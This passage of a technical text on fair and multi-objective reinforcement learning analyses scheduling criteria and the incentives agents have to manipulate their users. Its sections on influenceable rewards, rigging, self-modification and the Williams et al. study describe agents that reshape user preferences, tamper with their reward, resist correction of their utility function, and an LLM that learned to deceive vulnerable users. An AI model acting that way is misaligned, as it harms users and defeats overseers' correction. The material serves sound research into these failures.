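QFair raised the total reward, which suggests that the original policies did not maximise it well. But the crop with the lowest reward still received almost nothing. Only PPO trained on the Gini function raised that crop's reward substantially, and its total reward was much lower. All the adjusted policies used accrued reward, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from memory.

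### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues tested the different criteria on their staff rota. Each day for 30 days, the agent assigns three workers to three tasks with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The workers' skills are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and a worker with skill $S$ receives a dose of $1-S$ times the task's toxicity, plus random noise. For the monthly dose $D_i$, the utility is

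$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.02\,(D_i-400)}}.$$

Each worker contributes almost 1 at a low dose, 0.5 at 400, and almost 0 at a very high dose. A similar function scores daily doses, with its midpoint at 25. Mertens and colleagues trained four learners with three seeds each:

| Criterion | Learner | Schedule it learned |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | EUPG | Rotates all three workers, with doses near 400 each |
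| SER | A modified version of PPO | Rotates the two most skilled and gives the third most of the toxic work |
| RSR | A deep Q-network | Keeps each worker on the task that suits their skill |
| All three multiplied together | An evolution strategy | Gives the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often than under SER |

They conclude that the job is too dangerous for three people and that an employer who looked only at ESR or RSR might not notice. It is true that no schedule keeps everyone below 400. Ignoring the noise, dividing a worker's dose by $1-S$ gives the total toxicity of the tasks that worker did, and the tasks add up to 105 a day. Every schedule therefore satisfies

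$$\frac{D_1}{0.25}+\frac{D_2}{0.4}+\frac{D_3}{0.8} = 30\times105 = 3{,}150.$$

Equal doses would be about 406 each, but this does not explain why a learner would give one worker a dose of 1,680. We can investigate this by scoring three simple schedules without noise. Without noise, each schedule gives the same doses in every run, so its monthly utility is the same under ESR and SER. The combined score multiplies the average daily utility by the monthly utility under ESR and again by the monthly utility under SER.

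| Schedule | Doses of workers 1, 2 and 3 | Monthly utility (ESR and SER) | Combined score | Sum of squared doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 3 always does the most toxic task, worker 2 the least | 188, 120, 1,680 | 1.98 | 7.9 | 2.87 million |
| The most skilled worker does the most toxic task, the least skilled the least toxic | 525, 300, 240 | 1.92 | 10.9 | 0.42 million |
| Rotation with equal doses | 406, 406, 406 | 1.40 | At most 5.9 | 0.49 million |

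Sacrificing worker 3 scores much higher than equal doses under both ESR and SER. The ESR learner's rotation therefore shows that EUPG failed to find a schedule that scores higher under ESR, not that ESR protects the workers.

The S-shaped utility causes this result by rewarding concentrated harm, since extra exposure lowers utility less and less above 400. Starting from equal doses, pushing worker 3 far past 400 lowers that worker's utility by at most 0.47, while the other two gain about 0.5 each. The last column uses a penalty that grows with the square of the dose, so lower is better. The schedule that sacrifices worker 3 is by far the worst of the three by that measure.

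The combined learner did not find its best schedule either. Matching tasks to skills scores higher (10.9) than always giving worker 3 the most toxic task (7.9), mainly because matching keeps every daily dose below 25. The evolution strategy is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so the schedule it found is weak evidence about the combined objective. The experiment shows how much the criteria can matter to the schedule a learner ends up with, but the algorithms also differ, and three seeds are too few to separate the two effects.

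### Combining the two criteria

Instead of multiplying separate scores, Kim and colleagues combine ESR and SER in one formula, which they call aggregation–expectation–transformation (AET):

$$G\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{return vector})\big]\Big).$$

The function $F$ turns each run's returns into one or more utilities. The agent averages these across runs, and $G$ combines the averages into one score. This is ESR if $G$ is a plain sum and SER if $F$ leaves the returns unchanged. When both functions are nonlinear, the score can depend on what happens to each person within a run and on how people compare on average.

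One family of these objectives has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $F$ converts each person's return $x$ to $(x^\alpha-1)/\alpha$, and $G$ converts each person's average $y$ to $(y^{1-\alpha}-1)/(1-\alpha)$ and adds up the results. At $\alpha=0$, $F$ is a logarithm and the objective is ESR. At $\alpha=1$, $G$ is a sum of logarithms and the objective is SER. In the choice between (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), the best policy changes from the balanced action to the coin toss as $\alpha$ rises past exactly 0.5. At 0.5, $F$ is based on square roots, and the average of $\sqrt9$ and $\sqrt1$ equals $\sqrt4$, so the two policies tie.

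The AETDICE algorithm uses the telescoping reward for each utility in $F$, then chooses state-action frequencies to maximise $G$, much as FairDICE does. The problem remains concave if $G$ is concave, whatever the shape of $F$.

In the taxi task with two passenger groups, the policy for $\alpha=0.45$ chose at random between staying with the first group, as under SER, and switching to the second, as under ESR. As Kim and colleagues increased $\alpha$, more and more runs served only one group instead of both.

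They also trained the simulated four-legged robot using the exponential utility described earlier for $F$ and a logarithm for $G$, which rewards balance between the two directions. The robot moved in a single direction in each run but used both directions across runs. AETDICE scored 13.69, compared with 13.05 for the best of the other methods, which used equal linear weights. The score is a sum of two logarithms, so the geometric mean of the two average utilities was about 38% higher. A similar objective might suit a clinic where half a course of treatment does little good, so it is better to treat one group fully each month and rotate between groups.

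Kim and colleagues also fill some of the gaps in recorded data by copying each recorded step as if it had happened with a different total of accrued reward. This is valid because past reward does not affect how the environment responds. In a small grid task with three objectives and 30 recorded runs, the original data covered 32% of the possible combinations of state, accrued reward and time, and copying raised this to 74%. The policy's improvement over the recorded behaviour rose from 68% to 80% of the maximum, although results varied considerably between the five seeds.

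### Choosing a criterion for a deployment

When the objectives are people, the choice between SER and ESR should depend more on whether the same people take part each time than on how often the policy will run, which is the usual criterion. A hospital may use one policy for thousands of patients, but a good outcome for one patient does not compensate another who gets a bad one. A taxi company's regular passengers, by contrast, can receive something close to the average over a year.

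Even regular users may be unable to make up for a bad period. Double rations next month do not adequately compensate someone who gets no food this month. The designer should decide how long a person can reasonably wait and treat that period as one run. If the period is a month of 30 taxi shifts, and a coin toss decides which of two neighbourhoods each shift serves, a given neighbourhood has about a 5% chance of getting 10 shifts or fewer. Alternating between the neighbourhoods guarantees each one 15 shifts, but the agent has to remember which it served last.

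If only one person can benefit and there will be no second turn, the Nash product and the minimum are zero for every outcome, so under ESR the agent has no reason to choose one person over another or to draw lots. If the people have equal claims, a lottery is a good solution. It can be optimal under SER, but the people also need to be able to check that the draw is fair and final.

The designer also has to justify the shape of the utility function under either criterion. A dose-response curve describes what a toxin does to one body. Adding several people's curves together assumes that a large harm to one person is acceptable if it prevents enough smaller harms to others. A simple precaution is to score a few schedules by hand before training, including one that is obviously unfair. For the toxic rota, this would have shown that the utility function favours giving one worker four times the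 dose they would receive under an equal rotation.

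## Who can influence the weights?

An agent usually can't affect a market price, but it may be able to affect what its user wants. Suppose a study assistant can spend each day giving lessons, which deliver 2 units of learning, or showing videos, which deliver 10 units of entertainment. The user's weights are 0.9 on learning and 0.1 on entertainment, so a day of lessons is worth 1.8 and a day of videos is worth 1. The assistant can also spend a day advertising its videos. It delivers nothing that day, but from the next day the user's weights are 0.2 on learning and 0.8 on entertainment, so a day of videos is worth 8.

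The table shows the assistant's best five-day plan and its score under three designs. In the last column, the user passes an exam after two days, and the weights then change to 0.2 and 0.8 without any advertising.

| Weights that score each day | Best plan if the user would not change | Best plan if the user passes the exam |
|---|---|---|
| The user's weights on the first day | Teach for five days (9) | Teach for five days (9) |
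| The user's weights on the day itself | Advertise, then show videos (32) | Advertise, then show videos (32) |
| The weights the user would have had without the assistant | Teach for five days (9) | Teach for two days, then show videos (27.6) |

The second design rewards the assistant for changing the user. The assistant's plan under that design is worth only 4 by the user's initial weights. The first design removes that incentive, but the assistant keeps teaching after the exam, when the user would like to rest.

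The third design handles both cases well, but it needs a prediction of how the user would have changed without the assistant, which nobody can observe. It also disregards good influence. If the lessons are so enjoyable that the user wants to keep studying after the exam, the assistant still switches to videos, because the user would have wanted videos if there had been no lessons.

### Which version of the user should count?

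Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem as a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how the user evaluates the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action can change both the environment and the user:

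$$(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. With several objectives, this could be a weighted sum with weights $\mathbf{w}_\theta$. Any version of the user can evaluate any step, including steps that happen when the user is in a different state, so the designer has to choose whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices:

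| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at that step | Rewards the agent for changing the user |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores every earlier version of the user |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have been without the agent | Gives no credit for improving on that path |
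| Constrained real-time reward | The user at that step, but the agent must not alter how the user changes | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user at that step, with no planning ahead | Limits what the agent can do, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may prefer inaction | Often allows only inaction |

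In the paper's main example, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. Over three steps, real-time reward gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system shows them to him. Under final reward, a single step is enough, because Bob judges that step after it has changed him. Under initial reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts as his ordinary self. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and would make him one again if he recovered.

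A system that maximises a person's initial reward function can also push them away from their initial preferences. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. The system makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he now rates every step at −10.

Shortening the planning horizon helps in some cases. The study assistant has no reason to advertise if it plans only one day ahead, but if it plans two days ahead, it gives up 3.6 to earn 8. But a short horizon also removes the reason to avoid clickbait, which increases engagement immediately and reduces the user's trust later.

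Carroll and colleagues also explain why adding the user's weights to the augmented state does not solve the problem. The earlier equation for randomly changing weights uses real-time reward, which scores each step by the weights at that step. If the agent can affect how the weights change, the optimal policy is to do so whenever that raises its score.

They conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, and that designers can't avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. That judgement can't be derived from the mathematics alone. For example, if Bob's −100 and +100 described someone who hates exercise until it becomes a habit, many people would welcome the influence.

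Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They consider influence unavoidable, so they propose limiting it. Their agent maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, subject to limits on effects such as conflict between the user's short-term wants and long-term values, and how much the user would regret what happened when asked at the end. The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing. The proposal therefore depends heavily on a separate limit on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch, and somebody would still have to set the limits.

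### Learning the weights without steering them

Even if the right weights never change, an agent that learns them by asking questions may be able to choose the answer it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking rewards are easier to get.

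They define two conditions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function $R$ depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's history $h$ merely provides evidence about those facts:

$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A learning process is unriggable if its expected result does not depend on the agent's policy. For an agent that learns weights, this means that the expected learned weights are the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

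| What the child knows about the parents | Type of process | What the child can do |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Find out the answer |
| Their answers are independent, and either is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Choose whose answer counts, but not improve the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Choose the career by choosing the parent |

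Being unriggable is not enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it wants the other side to win. Either way, each colour has a 50% chance of being the one it wants to win. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

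A riggable process can make the agent accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, asking her is worse than asking the father under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because the reward available after asking her is 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking either one. Its reward function therefore still gave the two careers equal weight, and it chose the banker's money for an expected reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward function it received −0.1, when it could have received 0.9.

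Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to learn from what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise "the reward written in this envelope in an hour" can write its own reward. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never turned the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. The third design for the study assistant uses the same idea. The remedy has a drawback, because Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while the agent runs to be riggable. Letting a user change the weights at any time is such a process.

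### Agents that foresee changes to their own utility

An agent might also change its own utility function directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It makes the replacement, since nothing can score higher, and no longer needs to win at chess.
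- An ignorant agent judges by its current utility function but doesn't foresee that the replacement would change its behaviour. It is indifferent, so it may make the change by accident.
- A realistic agent judges by its current utility function and foresees the change. It declines, because its future self would stop trying to win.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy makes only harmless modifications to itself. However, the agent resists designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If that function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent has a reason to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out that a chess-playing agent will tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

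Standard weight-conditioned agents resemble the ignorant type. They plan as if their weights will never change, so they have no incentive to cause or resist a change.

### A test with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful thing.

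In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were just 2% of users. It identified them from hints in their background and treated the others normally. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

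Williams and colleagues describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic, and all the users were simulated. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can find these strategies when they increase reward, but not how often they would do so with real people.

### Why accrued reward is different

Under ESR, an agent can also change its marginal weights, for example by neglecting an objective so that later gains in it are worth more. This doesn't itself benefit the agent, because the utility function stays the same. Suppose utility is the square root of the total collected, and the agent can collect one unit today and another tomorrow. Collecting both gives a utility of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If the agent skips today's unit, tomorrow's unit adds 1 instead of 0.41, but the final utility is only 1.

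This protection requires the agent's reward to equal the exact change in utility. Suppose utility is the logarithm of a total that starts at 1, and the designer instead sets the reward for each delivery to its size times the marginal weight just before it. Three units delivered separately earn $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13 = 1.83$, while three delivered together earn 3. The final utility is $\log 4 = 1.39$ in both cases, so holding units back increases the agent's reward without increasing utility.

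### People who misreport

The people an agent serves may still have a reason to distort the weights. Suppose the agent gives each of 12 units to whichever of two people reports having received less so far. If both are honest, each gets 6. If Alice reports only half of what she has received, her reported total matches Bob's when she has twice as much, so she gets 8 and he gets 4. If Bob also reports half, each gets 6, but either can gain by reporting an even smaller fraction.

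How much a lie pays depends on the welfare function. *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels* (2018) describes a rule for sharing a radio channel that covers a whole family of them. Each time slot goes to the user with the highest

$$r_i\,x_i^{-\alpha},$$

where $r_i$ is the amount of data user $i$ could receive in that slot and $x_i$ is the user's accumulated total. In the long run, the rule maximises the sum of the totals at $\alpha=0$ and their product at $\alpha=1$, and it approaches the maximum possible minimum as $\alpha$ grows.

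If Alice hides past receipts, only $x_i$ changes. If she multiplies the reported value of every unit, past and present, by $c$, both terms change, which multiplies her score by $c^{1-\alpha}$. The table shows how many of every 12 units she gets in the long run if each unit is really worth 1 to both people.

| Welfare function | Alice halves her past total | Alice halves every value | Alice doubles every value |
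|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha=0$) | No effect | 0 | 12 |
| Nash product ($\alpha=1$) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 8 | About 7 | About 5 |
| Minimum | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A person can gain by exaggerating under the sum and by understating under the minimum. Under the Nash product, neither helps if the person rescales everything equally, but selective lies can. Kavitha, Altman and colleagues (2011), in *Fair scheduling in cellular systems in the presence of noncooperative mobiles*, consider a phone that could receive 7 units of data in a third of slots and 3 in the rest, while a second phone could always receive 4. The first phone gains by reporting half of its bad slots as good when $\alpha$ is below 1.75, or by reporting a tenth of them as good when $\alpha$ is below 6.85. Above those values, the false reports leave it worse off, because the scheduler credits it with data it never received.

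Verification can remove much of the incentive to lie. A phone that lies about half of its bad slots reports a good signal about two thirds of the time, twice as often as it should. Kavitha and colleagues design a scheduler that uses these frequencies, and prove that no phone gains by lying to it if the others are honest. For past receipts, the simplest safeguard is for the agent to keep its own record of what it delivers. If it must rely on reports, it can audit them. Alice's lie gains her 2 units, so with a one-in-four chance of an audit, the penalty must exceed 8 units, which is everything she received.

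Evidence can need protection too: where weights settle a bet between principals, Alice could win the cake by painting it red.

Preferences are harder to audit than deliveries. One option is to infer them from behaviour, so that people have to act against their preferences to misrepresent them. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies people who already prefer a sustainable option but act as if they don't, to attract a larger incentive. For example, a commuter who likes the train might drive for a while to earn a discount on train tickets. The commuter gains from this only if the extra discount is worth more to them than the train journeys they gave up.

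Mechanism design has limits when an agent has to ask people what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can gain by misreporting their preferences to existing methods that maximise either total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off person. It also proves that any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare, where $k$ is the number of people. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular person or choose between two fixed options.

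The limit is less severe if the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. In that case, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of people's reported weights on each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the data. For example, if five people want weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 on brevity, the median is 0.4. If the last person reports 1 instead, the median stays the same, whereas the average would rise from 0.40 to 0.44. Under further conditions, people have little to gain by lying, and the method approaches the best total welfare as the numbers of people and samples grow. But in a small group, the median can ignore a strong minority preference. If three people want weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the median is 0.1 however much the third person cares.
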